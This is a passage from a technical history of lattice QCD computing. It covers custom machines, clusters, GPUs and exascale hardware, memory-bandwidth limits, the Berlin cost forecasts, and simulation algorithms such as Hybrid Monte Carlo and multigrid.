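| APEmille | INFN, DESY | 2001 | 500 gigaflops (forecast) | $5 (forecast) |
| QCDOC | Columbia, UKQCD, RIKEN-Brookhaven, IBM | 2004–05 | about 4 teraflops per 12,288 processors | $1.1 |
| apeNEXT | INFN, DESY, Paris-Sud | 2005 | about 0.3 teraflops per rack | €1.2 |

The QCDSP and APEmille figures are for single precision, and the CP-PACS, QCDOC and apeNEXT figures are for double precision. The apeNEXT price is the least certain of the 2005 figures, because its builders had not yet run full programs on a large machine. For comparison, *Performance of machines for lattice QCD simulations* estimated that a commercial supercomputer on order for Munich would cost about €5 per sustained megaflop in 2007.

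### From QCDOC to Blue Gene

IBM's Blue Gene/L, which led the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers from 2004 to 2007, closely resembled QCDOC. Both used PowerPC 440 processor cores with 4 megabytes of memory on the same chip, and both connected each chip directly to its neighbours. Alan Gara had helped design QCDSP and QCDOC before becoming the architect of Blue Gene at IBM. Christ lists Sexton, Chen and Vranas as others from Columbia who worked on Blue Gene. The link between the two machines is therefore well established, although IBM also had its own reasons for building Blue Gene, which it first announced as a computer for biology.

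Blue Gene/L, the commercial version, suited lattice QCD less well than the original. It had two cores on each chip but no separate hardware for moving data between chips, so a program could not communicate while using both cores for arithmetic. *Performance of machines for lattice QCD simulations* estimated a cost of about $2 per megaflop, nearly twice that of QCDOC, assuming that QCD programs would sustain 17 per cent of peak performance. The estimate was rough because IBM's customers could not disclose what they had paid.

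By the time of Blue Gene/Q, designing a chip cost more than the Columbia group could raise, so the group joined IBM's project. Boyle, Kim and Christ designed the part of the chip that connects the processor to the rest of the system, and the team ran QCD programs on a simulator and then on the first hardware. A 10-petaflop Blue Gene/Q at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago supplied billions of processor-core hours for QCD before the machine shut down in March 2020.

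### Why PC clusters took over

A large custom chip cost a few million dollars to design, however many the manufacturer produced. PC makers could spread such costs over a mass market, but the five QCDOC sites had only about 45,000 chips between them. A design error could mean paying for much of the work again. Custom machines also tended to arrive late. Lippert reports delays of about two years for APEmille, apeNEXT and QCDOC, at a time when the clock speeds of PC processors were doubling every 21 months. A two-year delay therefore roughly halved a custom machine's advantage over PCs.

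The first PC clusters had slow networks. Steven Gottlieb, a physicist at Indiana University, built one from 32 PCs in 1998 for $25,000. With a block of 14⁴ points on each PC, it sustained 1.4 gigaflops, or $18 per megaflop. With blocks of 4⁴ points, the cost rose to $87 per megaflop. A PC working alone processed a block of that size at 118 megaflops, but each PC in the cluster ran at only 9 megaflops.

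Faster networks helped, as did features that manufacturers had added to PC processors for sound and video. These included units that perform the same operation on several numbers at once, and instructions that fetch data before the program needs them. In *Lattice QCD on PCs?* (2001), Lüscher showed that programs written to use these features ran about ten times as fast as benchmarks from the year before. By then a cluster with a fast network cost $3–4 per sustained megaflop in single precision. Lüscher also pointed out that even small groups could afford one and use it to try new methods.

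In 2003 Lippert compared a cluster of 512 processors with two custom machines, QCDOC and apeNEXT, for a realistic calculation on a grid of 32³ × 64 points. All three cost about $1 per sustained megaflop. The cluster gave off 12 times as much heat as QCDOC for the same work and could not use more than 512 processors on this grid, whereas QCDOC could use over 16,000. Custom machines therefore kept their advantage for generating long chains of configurations. For most other work, clusters were about as cheap, needed no chip design, and could be upgraded as better parts came on the market.

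### Graphics processors and exascale systems

Physicists next turned to video-game hardware. In 2005 some considered the Cell chip, designed for the PlayStation 3, with a peak speed of 256 gigaflops in single precision. They guessed that a lattice program might sustain only 15–20 per cent of this, because the memory could not deliver data fast enough. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which have many simple arithmetic units and fast memory, proved more useful. Zoltán Fodor's group in Budapest and Wuppertal started running lattice QCD on gaming cards in 2006, one of the first uses of GPUs in science. Physicists at Boston University and Jefferson Lab in Virginia took up the idea and developed QUDA, a free library of lattice QCD routines for GPUs. By 2011 a Jefferson Lab cluster was sustaining 100 teraflops. Gaming cards supplied about 90 per cent of its computing power, according to Jefferson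 Lab's *JLab Cluster Tops 100 Teraflops*.

GPUs are much faster in low precision than in double precision, and solvers can take advantage of this. Given an approximate solution x of M x = b, the program calculates the remaining error, r = b − M x, in double precision. It then solves M t = r approximately, using single or half precision (32 or 16 bits), adds t to x and repeats until r is small enough. The result has double-precision accuracy, but most of the numbers that pass through memory take up half or a quarter of the space they would in double precision.

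QUDA now runs on GPUs from several manufacturers. Aarts and colleagues report that one European program for generating configurations at the physical point needed a tenth as many node-hours after its developers used QUDA to move the heaviest work to GPUs. (A node is one of the computers in a cluster or supercomputer.) The largest systems are now exascale, with peak speeds above 10¹⁸ operations a second. Christ reported in 2024 that a QCD program sustained 16 petaflops on 2,048 of the 9,472 nodes of Frontier, an exascale machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

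In *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025), Clark, Hanlon and colleagues adapted a calculation of the force between two protons or neutrons to these systems. GPUs could already solve the linear equations it required, but two other steps ran only on ordinary processors. With everything on GPUs, the program needed up to 240 times fewer node-hours than the group's earlier version on a machine without GPUs. A calculation that used to take a year now takes a few days. The factor of 240 reflects new software as well as new hardware, and the two machines' nodes are not equivalent.

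Exascale machines have powerful nodes but relatively slow networks. On El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, Clark and colleagues gained little from using more than 8 nodes on one task. They therefore ran many independent tasks at once, one for each of the 192 time steps on each of 7 configurations, using 192 × 7 × 8 = 10,752 nodes. They had the full machine for six hours before the laboratory switched it to classified work. This approach suits measurements on stored configurations, but it does not speed up the generation of a single chain of configurations.

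### How memory limits the speed

Grebe (2026), in *Toward Compute-Bound Lattice-QCD Software*, calculated how far memory bandwidth limits a program that applies M, for a common formulation of quarks. Each grid point requires 1,920 operations: 168 for each of its eight neighbours, 552 for a term that reduces the error from the lattice spacing, and 24 for a final multiplication. The amount of data moved depends on how much of it the processor can keep in its cache, a small, fast memory, and reuse for neighbouring points.

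| Data for each grid point | Without reuse | With perfect reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Quark field read | 9 × 24 = 216 numbers | 24 numbers |
| Link matrices read | 8 × 18 = 144 numbers | 4 × 18 = 72 numbers |
| Extra term read | 72 numbers | 72 numbers |
| Result written | 24 numbers | 24 numbers |
| Total at 4 bytes per number | 1,824 bytes | 768 bytes |

The program therefore performs between about 1.05 (1,920/1,824) and 2.5 (1,920/768) operations for each byte moved. Current processors can do 10–30 operations in the time they take to fetch one byte, so they are idle most of the time. Lattice programs have typically reached about 10 per cent of peak speed. One carefully tuned program ran at 435 gigaflops on a processor with a peak of about 5 teraflops, or 8 per cent.

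CP-PACS and QCDOC did much better, at roughly 40 to 50 per cent, because their designers had matched the memory to the arithmetic. Ordinary processors moved away from this balance, as arithmetic sped up much more than memory access did. Lippert noted in 2003 that a PC with an Intel 486 processor could do about one operation for each number it fetched, while a Pentium 4 could do 10 to 20. Grebe's range for current machines is equivalent to 40–120 operations per single-precision number.

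One solution is to reuse the link matrices after fetching them. A measurement requires solving M x = b for many sources b on the same configuration, so a program that handles N sources together can read the matrices once for all N. With perfect reuse, the traffic per source falls from 768 bytes to 192 + 576/N. For 16 sources that is 228 bytes, or 8.4 operations per byte. The ratio approaches 10 as N grows.

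The gain is larger with multigrid, a method that speeds up the solution by first solving a smaller problem on a coarser grid. Each point and link on the coarse grid has a dense matrix, typically of 64 × 64 numbers. With one source, the processor uses each of these numbers once and performs only about one operation per byte. With 16 sources, it performs 12.8 operations per byte, even if it reuses nothing from neighbouring points.

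Grebe wrote a program called qc that combines the two techniques. On a grid of 32³ × 48 points, it reached 53 per cent of peak speed on a cluster at Brookhaven, 29 per cent on the Perlmutter supercomputer in California and 24 per cent on a cluster at Fermilab, near Chicago. On a grid of 64³ × 128 points, these figures fell to 47, 18 and 18 per cent. The Brookhaven cluster did best because its processors can do only about 10 operations per byte fetched, compared with 32–33 on the other two. Peter Boyle, one of QCDOC's designers, had specified the cluster for lattice QCD.

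All of these tests ran on ordinary processors, and work to adapt qc to GPUs is still under way. The approach seems to help on GPUs too. Clark and colleagues solved for several sources together in QUDA and gained up to a factor of three. There are fewer chances to do this when generating configurations. Better code can also speed up individual routines. In *Record-Remix-Replay* (2026), an automated search over program variants cut the running time of QUDA's most time-consuming routine, which applies the coarse-grid matrix, by 28.4 per cent on an AMD chip.

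### Chips designed for AI

Training and running AI models takes large amounts of low-precision arithmetic. *Energy Efficiency trends in HPC* (2025) explains that GPU makers devote more of each chip to low precision, and less to double precision, because the AI market is so large. According to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), Nvidia's B200 can do about 40 teraflops in double precision, but the B300, a version of the same design adapted further for AI, can do only about 1.2. The next generation, Rubin, returns to about 33 teraflops.

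A drop in double-precision speed as large as the B300's would make arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, the limit on double-precision lattice QCD calculations. Double precision doubles the memory traffic, so applying M involves at most 1.25 operations per byte. At 1.2 teraflops, a chip could process only 1–2.3 terabytes of lattice data a second. This is several times less than the B300's memory can deliver, so part of the memory bandwidth would go unused.

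A program can avoid this by using double precision only where it must. In *Mixed precision solvers with half-precision floating point numbers for Lattice QCD*, Kanamori, Matsufuru and colleagues (2026) tested half precision on the type of processor used in Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. Half precision covers a narrow range of sizes, so as the remaining error shrinks during a solve, some of its components become too small to represent and turn into zeros. This made the method that works in single precision inefficient, so they repeatedly scaled the numbers back up to a suitable size. Their solver then needed at most 20 per cent more iterations than a double-precision one, on a processor that does half-precision arithmetic four times as fast as double-precision arithmetic. They used the simplest form of M, while large current simulations mostly use a more complicated one. The work prepares for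 Fugaku's successor, which will use Nvidia GPUs.

Another option is emulation, which builds a double-precision result from many low-precision operations. Nvidia lists about 200 teraflops for Rubin with emulation, six times its native double-precision speed. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) reports that emulation multiplied large matrices as accurately as ordinary double precision and up to 2.3 times as fast on a current Nvidia data-centre chip. These gains are for large, dense matrices, but the link matrices in lattice QCD are only 3 × 3. The coarse grids of multigrid, with their larger matrices and many sources, look like a better match.

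Aarts and colleagues accept half and single precision inside solvers, but say that lattice QCD still needs fast and reliable double precision elsewhere. Rounding errors can build up in sums over the whole grid and in the long sequences of steps that generate configurations, and larger grids make this worse. They would accept emulated double precision if it were fast and thoroughly verified.

### What European physicists asked for in 2026

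Their paper, from July 2026, sets out what lattice physicists want from future European supercomputers. They most want high memory bandwidth and fast, low-latency networks, followed by GPUs with large memories. They would also like networks with short, direct connections between neighbouring parts of the grid, like those in the machines of the 1990s.

Many of the requests from Aarts and colleagues concern how public bodies choose and run computers. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, gives much weight to peak speed when it buys a machine. They want it to test candidate machines with programs from lattice QCD and other fields that depend on memory and communication. They ask for five- and ten-year plans, because adapting a large program to a new type of machine takes years. They also want computing centres to include lattice programs in their routine tests, since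 even small software updates regularly break them, and to employ more specialists who can tune programs for new hardware. They welcome the growth of AI computing but ask for a balanced share of machine time for other sciences.

The users making these requests have an interest in the outcome, but Grebe's measurements support the point about peak speed. A Perlmutter node without GPUs has a peak of 10.9 teraflops in single precision, compared with 7.7 for a node of the Brookhaven cluster. On the smaller grid, the Perlmutter node sustained 3.1 teraflops and the Brookhaven node 4.1 with the same solver.

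## Adding sea quarks and forecasting the cost, 1987–2001

Faster machines made quenched calculations precise enough to expose the error in the approximation, but simulating sea quarks also required a way to handle the determinant det M[U]. On a grid of 32³ × 64 points, M has about 25 million rows, twelve for each point, and no computer can repeatedly evaluate a determinant that large. In 1987 Simon Duane, Anthony Kennedy, Brian Pendleton and Duncan Roweth published Hybrid Monte Carlo (HMC), which avoids calculating the determinant. HMC made exact simulations with sea quarks practical, but the computing time they needed rose so steeply for lighter quarks that physicists began trying to forecast when realistic masses would be feasible.

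### Why one link affects the whole grid

In the equations of QCD, a quark field interacts only with the fields next to it. In a simulation with sea quarks, however, the probability of changing one link depends on every other link, as de Forcrand explained in *Fermionic Monte Carlo algorithms for lattice QCD* (1997). Quark fields anticommute, meaning q(x)q(y) = −q(y)q(x). Ordinary numbers do not, so a program cannot store quark fields and update them as it does link matrices. It has to work with det M[U] instead, and this determinant does not split into factors that each depend on a small region.

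Suppose that a Metropolis program changes one link, which alters M by a matrix Δ. For each sea quark, the ratio of the new weight to the old contains the factor

det(M + Δ) ÷ det M = det(1 + ΔM⁻¹).

The only non-zero entries of Δ join the two ends of the link, so the program needs only the few entries of M⁻¹ for those two points. But to find them, it must solve M z = b over the whole grid, once with b at each end. A grid of 2.1 million points has 8.4 million links, so one pass through the grid would take at least 17 million solves.

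### Replacing the determinant with linear equations

An identity for bell-curve integrals gives a way round this. For two sea quarks of equal mass, the weight contains the square of the determinant, and

(det M)² = constant × ∫ dφ exp(−φ†(M†M)⁻¹φ).

Here φ is an auxiliary field of ordinary complex numbers, twelve at each grid point, and the dagger means transposing and taking complex conjugates. A program can sample φ with little computation by filling a field η with random numbers from a bell curve and setting φ = M†η. With φ fixed, the weight of a configuration is exp(−S[U] − φ†(M†M)⁻¹φ). To evaluate the second term in the exponent, the program solves M†M x = φ and multiplies x by φ†.

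The identity needs the square because the integral may not converge for a single power of the determinant. This made pairs of equal-mass quarks the natural choice, and for many years most simulations left out the strange sea quark. The auxiliary field also does not reduce the computation needed for one-link updates, since changing any link still changes x everywhere. To use each solve more efficiently, a program has to move all the links at once.

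### How Hybrid Monte Carlo works

Random changes to all the links together would nearly always raise the action so much that the Metropolis test rejected them. HMC instead moves the links along a path that keeps the total weight almost constant. It treats them as the positions of particles in an imaginary mechanical system, which evolves in a fictitious time τ:

1. Draw a random field η and set φ = M†η.
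2. Give every link a random momentum p from a bell curve.
3. Define the energy H = ½Σp² + S[U] + φ†(M†M)⁻¹φ, and follow the equations of motion in short steps of length δτ. Each step moves the links for half the interval, updates the momenta using the force on each link, and moves the links for the other half.
4. After a total time of about one, compare the final energy with the initial energy. Accept the new configuration with probability min(1, exp(−ΔH)), and otherwise keep the old one.

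An exact solution of the equations would conserve H, and the program would accept every proposal. The finite steps cause small errors in H, but the test in step 4 corrects for them, so the chain still samples the right distribution. This correction needs accurate arithmetic because, as de Forcrand pointed out, ΔH is a number of order one obtained by subtracting two numbers that grow with the size of the grid.

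Each step requires computing the force from the auxiliary field, which means solving the linear equations again. In *Lattice Gauge Theory and High Performance Computing*, Jansen gave a typical step size of about 0.01, so a path of length one takes about 100 steps. He used this number to explain why simulations with sea quarks needed about 100 times more computation.

### Why light quarks cost so much

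The number of iterations an iterative solver needs grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of M. The smallest eigenvalue is roughly the quark mass in grid units, so the number of iterations grows as 1/m_q, as Ukawa explains.

Lighter quarks also require shorter steps. De Forcrand estimated that the error in H over a whole path grows as √V × m_q⁻³ × δτ², where V is the number of grid points. To keep the acceptance rate constant, δτ must shrink as V^(−1/4) × m_q^(3/2). The number of paths between independent configurations rises too, in his view as 1/m_q. Multiplying the work per iteration, the number of iterations, the number of steps and the number of paths gives

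cost ∝ V × m_q⁻¹ × V^(1/4) m_q^(−3/2) × m_q⁻¹ = V^(5/4) × m_q^(−7/2).

Halving the quark mass on a fixed grid therefore multiplies the computation required by about 11. But the box should also grow in proportion to 1/m_π, and m_π is proportional to the square root of m_q. If L is the number of points along each side, V is L⁴ and m_q falls as L⁻², so the computation grows as L⁵ × L⁷ = L¹². A similar analysis without sea quarks gave L⁶. Halving the quark mass and enlarging the box to match then takes 64 times as much computation with sea quarks and 8 times as much without.

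De Forcrand obtained the same L¹² law for one-link Metropolis updates and for a newer method that used many auxiliary fields. He suspected that all three algorithms failed to speed up the same slow modes of the quark matrix. The law holds only in the limit of large grids and light quarks, which simulations had barely begun to explore, and it does not give the absolute amount of computation. He thought the separate powers of V and m_q were a better guide at larger masses.

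Costs also might not rise smoothly. Peardon's *Progress in lattice algorithms* reviewed evidence from 2001 that the step-by-step integration becomes unstable beyond a critical step length, which shrinks as the quark mass approaches zero.

### Forecasts before Berlin

Wilson was much more pessimistic than the physicists who in 1983 had expected sea quarks to add little to the computer time. According to *Kenneth G. Wilson* (2014), a collection of anecdotes, he greeted an unannounced visitor in the 1980s by saying that there was too little computing power to extract experimental numbers from lattice QCD. He stopped working on the subject around 1985.

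At the 1989 lattice conference on Capri, Wilson said the field needed "both a 10⁸ increase in computing power AND spectacular algorithmic advances" before useful interaction with experiments could begin (published talk, quoted in Jansen 2008, *Lattice QCD*). Machines then ran at 10–100 gigaflops, so Jansen took this to mean at least an exaflop, although by 2008 groups were running realistic simulations at a few hundred teraflops. Wilson had not said how far faster machines and better algorithms could substitute for each other. In 2004 he called the prospects "considerably rosier" than when he had left the field.

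Iwasaki made a more detailed forecast in the mid-1990s, for the CP-PACS computer then under construction. With Wilson's formulation of quarks, generating 2,000 HMC paths on a grid of 32³ × 64 points would take 65 days when the pion had 0.6 times the mass of the rho meson, 109 days at a ratio of 0.5 and 187 days at 0.4. With staggered quarks, which have one spin component at each point instead of four, it would take 6, 12 and 34 days at the same ratios. Iwasaki estimated that an entire quenched calculation at six quark masses, on a grid with eight times as many points, would take 58 days.

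The ratio m_π/m_ρ is a convenient measure of the quark mass, because the pion gets much lighter as the quarks do, while the rho's mass changes little. In nature the ratio is 0.18. Iwasaki's times for Wilson quarks grow only 2.9-fold as the ratio falls from 0.6 to 0.4, partly because he kept the number of paths the same at every mass. Experience on the finished machine suggested a much steeper rise.

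### The Berlin formula

At the annual lattice conference in Berlin in 2001, six physicists presented cost estimates in a panel discussion. The best-known formula came from Akira Ukawa, on behalf of CP-PACS and a second Japanese collaboration, JLQCD. They had fitted it to their own runs with two sea quarks in an improved version of Wilson's formulation. Onogi (2009), in *Recent Progress in Lattice QCD*, gives it as

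cost in teraflop-years = 2.8 × (N/1,000) × (0.6 ÷ (m_π/m_ρ))⁶ × (L/3 fm)⁵ × (0.1 fm/a)⁷,

where N is the number of configurations and L is now the length of the box in femtometres. A teraflop-year, a year's work at one teraflop, is 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Jansen's lecture writes the formula differently, with the powers (L/a)⁵ and (r₀/a)², where r₀ is a standard length of about 0.5 fm. The powers of *a* again combine to a⁻⁷, so the two versions scale identically. For 1,000 configurations at Onogi's reference values, Jansen's version gives about 2.5 teraflop-years instead of 2.8.

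The table applies Onogi's version to 1,000 configurations in a 3 fm box at a spacing of 0.1 fm. The last column assumes a machine that sustains 4 teraflops, about the speed of a large QCDOC.

| m_π/m_ρ | Teraflop-years | Time at 4 teraflops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 8.4 | 2 years |
| 0.4 | 32 | 8 years |
| 0.3 | 180 | 45 years |
| 0.18 (nature) | 3,800 | 960 years |

Physicists came to call this rise the "Berlin Wall". At a spacing of 0.05 fm, which the quenched CP-PACS calculation had reached, every entry would be 128 times as large. Onogi's text gives lower figures than his formula: 25 teraflop-years rather than 37 for a pion of 300 MeV, and "more than 600" rather than 3,800 at the physical point.

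The fitted powers are close to de Forcrand's. L⁵ equals V^(5/4), and the sixth power of the pion mass corresponds to the cube of the quark mass, compared with his preferred power of 7/2. He had mentioned the cube as a possibility but thought it too optimistic. The Berlin formula gives a much smaller benefit from coarser grids, a factor of 2⁷, or 128, for doubling the spacing. De Forcrand had suggested that a formulation accurate enough to allow that doubling might reduce the computation by a factor of 2¹², or about 4,000.

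The entries near the bottom of the table are the least certain. Farchioni, Gebert and colleagues pointed out in *On the price of light quarks* (2002) that the panel had measured the computation needed at relatively heavy quark masses and extrapolated to light ones. They ran tests down to one fifth of the strange quark's mass, using a different algorithm and a very coarse grid with a spacing of 0.27 fm. The computation needed for an independent value grew as about the fourth power of 1/m_π for the average over the grid's smallest squares, but only as the third power for the pion mass. With a fourth power in the Berlin formula, reducing the ratio from 0.6 to 0.18 would multiply the computation by about 120 instead of 1,400. Their estimates were lower than most of the panel's, though they had not yet systematically tested how the computation grew on finer grids.

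Other panellists estimated how much computing it would take to repeat the CP-PACS quenched spectrum calculation with sea quarks. In *Cost of dynamical quark simulations*, Wittig based his estimate on runs by two European collaborations, UKQCD and QCDSF. He assumed 400 configurations on the finest grid, with a spacing of 0.07 fm and 48 points along each side. He then multiplied the computing needed for the run with the lightest quarks by four to allow for the heavier masses and coarser grids. The total was 95 teraflop-years if the lightest quark had half the strange quark's mass, 250 at a quarter and 550 at an eighth.

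Wittig had too few data on larger grids to measure how the required computation depended on volume, so he took that exponent from an earlier study. His fit also predicted about ten times as much computation as that study, and he could not explain why. *Cost of QCD simulations with nf = 2 dynamical Wilson fermions* (2002), another contribution to the panel, concluded that matching the quenched precision would require a 100-teraflop system. Peardon summarized the estimates as 10–100 teraflop-years, which excludes Wittig's two lighter cases.

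Because of these computing demands, Jansen advised physicists to simulate only heavier quarks and extrapolate to the physical point with chiral perturbation theory, which predicts how hadron properties change as quarks get lighter. He said that whether a ratio of 0.4 was low enough for this to work was a major research topic.

### Gottlieb's lower estimate

Steven Gottlieb gave the panel a much lower figure. In *Cost of dynamical quark simulations with improved staggered quarks*, he started from a run the MILC collaboration was carrying out with all three light sea quarks. The grid had 28³ × 96 points and a spacing of 0.09 fm, and the two lightest quarks each had one fifth the strange quark's mass. He put the computing needed for 400 configurations at 0.145 teraflop-years.

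Gottlieb then estimated the computing needed to halve the spacing to 0.045 fm, slightly finer than the finest quenched CP-PACS grid. Sixteen times as many points, twice as many steps and up to twice as many solver iterations would multiply the work by up to 64. He allowed another factor of two in case successive configurations resembled each other for longer, and a further factor of two for runs at heavier quark masses. His estimate was 10–40 teraflop-years, compared with 2–4 for a spacing of 0.06 fm.

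For a comparable grid, with 400 configurations, a 2.5 fm box, a spacing of 0.045 fm and an assumed m_π/m_ρ of 0.4, the Berlin formula gives about 1,400 teraflop-years. This differs from Gottlieb's estimate mainly because staggered quarks needed less computation at the starting point. Their computation also grew less steeply as the quarks got lighter. Under the usual scaling rules, halving the light quark mass would quadruple the work, but in MILC's runs the work rose only 2.4-fold because the solver no longer took up most of the time. The spacing explains little of the difference, since Gottlieb's factor of 64 to 256 brackets the formula's 128.

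Gottlieb's low estimate of the computing required had caveats. His lightest quarks were still about five times too heavy, and staggered simulations relied on the disputed fourth root of the determinant. He also had no measurements of how the resemblance between successive configurations changed on finer grids. But he questioned whether the most demanding runs were worth the computing time. The finest quenched CP-PACS grid had few configurations and larger errors than the coarser ones, and he wondered how much the continuum results would change without it.

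Gottlieb began his write-up by calling the previous twenty years of his life "evidence of my inability to estimate the time and effort necessary" to calculate the hadron spectrum. When he started his first Monte Carlo calculation, as a young researcher at Fermilab, he was used to pen-and-paper work that took a few months at most, and he had not imagined doing similar simulations two decades later. He still defended his estimate as reasonable, though he said many in the audience were surprised.

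## The algorithms that made realistic quark masses affordable, 2001–2010

The Berlin forecasts of August 2001 applied to HMC in more or less its original form. A month earlier, Hasenbusch had proposed a change to HMC in *Speeding up the Hybrid-Monte-Carlo algorithm for dynamical fermions*. Lighter quarks take more computing for several reasons, and he started with the shorter steps along each path because physicists had paid them the least attention.

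### Splitting the determinant

Hasenbusch introduced a second matrix, M̃, which describes a heavier quark, and rewrote the determinant as

(det M)² = (det M̃)² × (det M̃⁻¹M)².

Each factor gets its own auxiliary field. The product of the factors does not depend on the heavier mass, so the chain still samples the right distribution. The ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue is lower for M̃ and for M̃⁻¹M than for M. Each factor therefore exerts a smaller force on the links, and the program can take longer steps without more rejections. The extra solves for the heavier quark need few iterations.

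He tested the idea in a two-dimensional toy model. Making the quark lighter forced him to cut the step from 0.040 to 0.022 with the standard method, but only from 0.054 to 0.051 with the split determinant. At the lighter mass, the split determinant required half the total work. Ali Khan, Bakeyev and colleagues then reported a speed-up of more than a factor of three in a typical QCD run in *Accelerating the Hybrid Monte Carlo algorithm*.

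### Different time steps for different forces

A program can recompute weak forces less often than strong ones. In 1992, James Sexton and Donald Weingarten published a scheme that gives each force its own step size. It helped little with sea quarks at first, because programs computed the whole quark force as a single term, which took a lot of computing time.

In *HMC algorithm with multiple time scale integration and mass preconditioning*, Urbach, Jansen and colleagues combined the scheme with Hasenbusch's splitting. They chose the heavier quark's mass so that the force that took the most computing was also the weakest. In their run with the lightest quarks, with a pion mass of about 380 MeV, this force was on average 42 times weaker than the undivided quark force. Along each path, the program calculated this force about 10 times, the heavier quark's force about 60 times, and the gluon force,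 which takes almost no computing, about 300 times.

The splitting and the separate step sizes reduced the applications of M needed for the same path from about 720,000 to about 57,000. The old method also needed 240 solves at the true quark mass. The group ran only a few paths the old way, so it could not compare how quickly the two methods produce independent configurations.

### Domain decomposition

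In *Schwarz-preconditioned HMC algorithm for two-flavour lattice QCD*, Martin Lüscher of CERN separated the forces by distance instead of by mass. He divided the grid into blocks less than 1 fm across. Because M couples only neighbouring points, its determinant is the product of one determinant for each block and a factor for the coupling between blocks. Because the blocks are small, the eigenvalues of each block's matrix stay away from zero however light the quark is, so the equations inside the block stay easy to solve. Only the coupling factor requires solving equations on the whole grid.

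Lüscher found that the average forces from the gluons, the blocks and the coupling between blocks were in the ratio 32 : 8 : 1. The quark mass noticeably affected only the coupling force, and only far from the block edges, where that force was already tiny. He kept the links at the edges fixed during each path, which weakened the coupling force further, and shifted the blocks by a random amount between paths so that every link was eventually updated. Different processors could work on different blocks with little communication. The tests took about half a year on eight nodes of a PC cluster.

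The table gives the number of whole-grid solves at the true quark mass needed to get one independent value of the average over the grid's smallest squares. All the runs used boxes about 2 fm across and grid spacings of about 0.08 fm.

| Approximate pion mass | Plain HMC | Lüscher | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 665 MeV | 1,800 ± 800 | 690 ± 290 | 90 ± 30 |
| 485 MeV | 5,100 ± 500 | 500 ± 170 | 110 ± 30 |
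| 380 MeV | – | 280 ± 90 | 230 ± 90 |

Plain HMC needed almost three times as many solves at the middle mass as at the heaviest, whereas Lüscher's count showed no sign of rising. These counts overstate the gain because they leave out the work on blocks and heavier quarks. For the heaviest pion, Urbach and colleagues needed a twentieth as many solves as plain HMC, but about half as many applications of M. For the middle pion, they needed about a seventh as many applications of M, so the advantage grew as the quarks got lighter.

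### Odd numbers of quarks

The auxiliary-field identity handles quarks in pairs of equal mass. A single strange quark needs the square root of det(M†M), and staggered quarks need other fractional powers. Kennedy reported in *Algorithms for Lattice QCD with Dynamical Fermions* (2004) that all large staggered simulations with two or three sea quarks had used an approximate method called the R algorithm. It has no acceptance test, so it samples a slightly wrong distribution, with an error proportional to the square of the step size. When the steps are too long, HMC alerts the user by rejecting nearly every proposal, while the R algorithm gives a wrong answer without this warning.

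Rational HMC, which Kennedy developed with Michael Clark, restores the test. It replaces the fractional power with a ratio of polynomials, written as a sum of simple terms:

(M†M)^(−1/2) ≈ α₀ + α₁/(M†M + β₁) + α₂/(M†M + β₂) + …

The systems of equations for these terms differ only by a constant on the diagonal, so one run of the solver handles them all. With enough terms, the approximation error is smaller than the computer's rounding error. The method also offers another way to weaken the forces, by writing the determinant as a product of n identical nth roots, each with its own auxiliary field. *High-Performance Simulations of Higher Representations of Wilson Fermions* (2025) describes a simulation code that includes both rational HMC and Hasenbusch's splitting.

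### Deflation and multigrid

These methods reduced the number of difficult solves, but each solve still took longer for lighter quarks. This is because an iterative solver removes error last from the low modes, the patterns across the grid that M multiplies by a very small number.

Deflation finds the low modes in advance, solves the equations for them directly and leaves the rest to the iterative solver. The number of low modes grows with the volume of the box, which would make this impractical on large grids. In 2007 Lüscher found that low modes resemble each other locally, so cutting a few approximate ones into blocks gives enough pieces to build nearly all the others. Jansen reported that with this version the amount of computation hardly depended on the quark mass down to about 5 MeV, although the measurements supporting this stopped at about 20 MeV.

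Multigrid takes the idea further by treating the blocks as points of a coarser grid, with its own smaller system of equations. The program can coarsen that grid again. It alternates between levels, removing short-range errors on the fine grid and long-range errors on the coarse ones. The number of iterations then becomes almost independent of the quark mass. Preparing the coarse grids takes time, so multigrid saves the most time when a group solves for many sources on one configuration. During HMC the links keep changing, so the program has to keep updating the coarse grids.

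### Improved actions and Wilson quarks

Faster algorithms reduce the work on a given grid, while a better formulation can make a coarser grid accurate enough. Improved actions add terms that cancel the leading error from the grid. Many groups also smooth the links before using them in M, which suppresses fluctuations at the scale of the grid spacing.

In Wilson's formulation of quarks, the smallest eigenvalue of M can also come arbitrarily close to zero on some configurations, which can make HMC unstable. Giusti (2006), in *Light dynamical fermions on the lattice*, reviewed measurements showing that this eigenvalue fluctuates less in larger boxes and on finer grids. At spacings up to 0.09 fm, a box 2.4 fm across was more than large enough for stable runs with a 300 MeV pion. Physicists already needed boxes of that size to fit the hadrons.

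### The dispute over roots

Staggered quarks still needed the least computing, but taking a root of their determinant to remove the surplus copies remained controversial. Critics worried that this might violate locality, the requirement that a field directly affects only points within a range that shrinks to zero with the lattice spacing. The standard argument that different formulations agree in the continuum limit depends on locality.

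Kennedy described tests of the most obvious candidate for a rooted theory, which uses the square root of the staggered matrix. As the lattice spacing shrank, the range of this square root stayed roughly constant and comparable to the distance over which pions carry forces, so it is not local. Kennedy accepted that some other, local matrix might have the same determinant, but pointed out that nobody had found one, and that consistency would require using it for measurements as well as for the sea quarks. Giusti likewise concluded that without a known local action it was unclear how to define the continuum theory.

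Comparisons with other formulations gave indirect evidence about the effect of rooting. Onogi collected results for the ratio of the kaon's decay constant to the pion's. One calculation with rooted sea quarks gave 1.189 ± 0.007. Four groups that used other formulations and included all three light sea quarks obtained values between 1.19 and 1.22, the most precise of which had an error of about 0.014. Rooting was therefore unlikely to have caused an error of several per cent, at least in this ratio, but the comparison could not rule out a smaller error or resolve the objection of principle.

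### Chirally symmetric quarks

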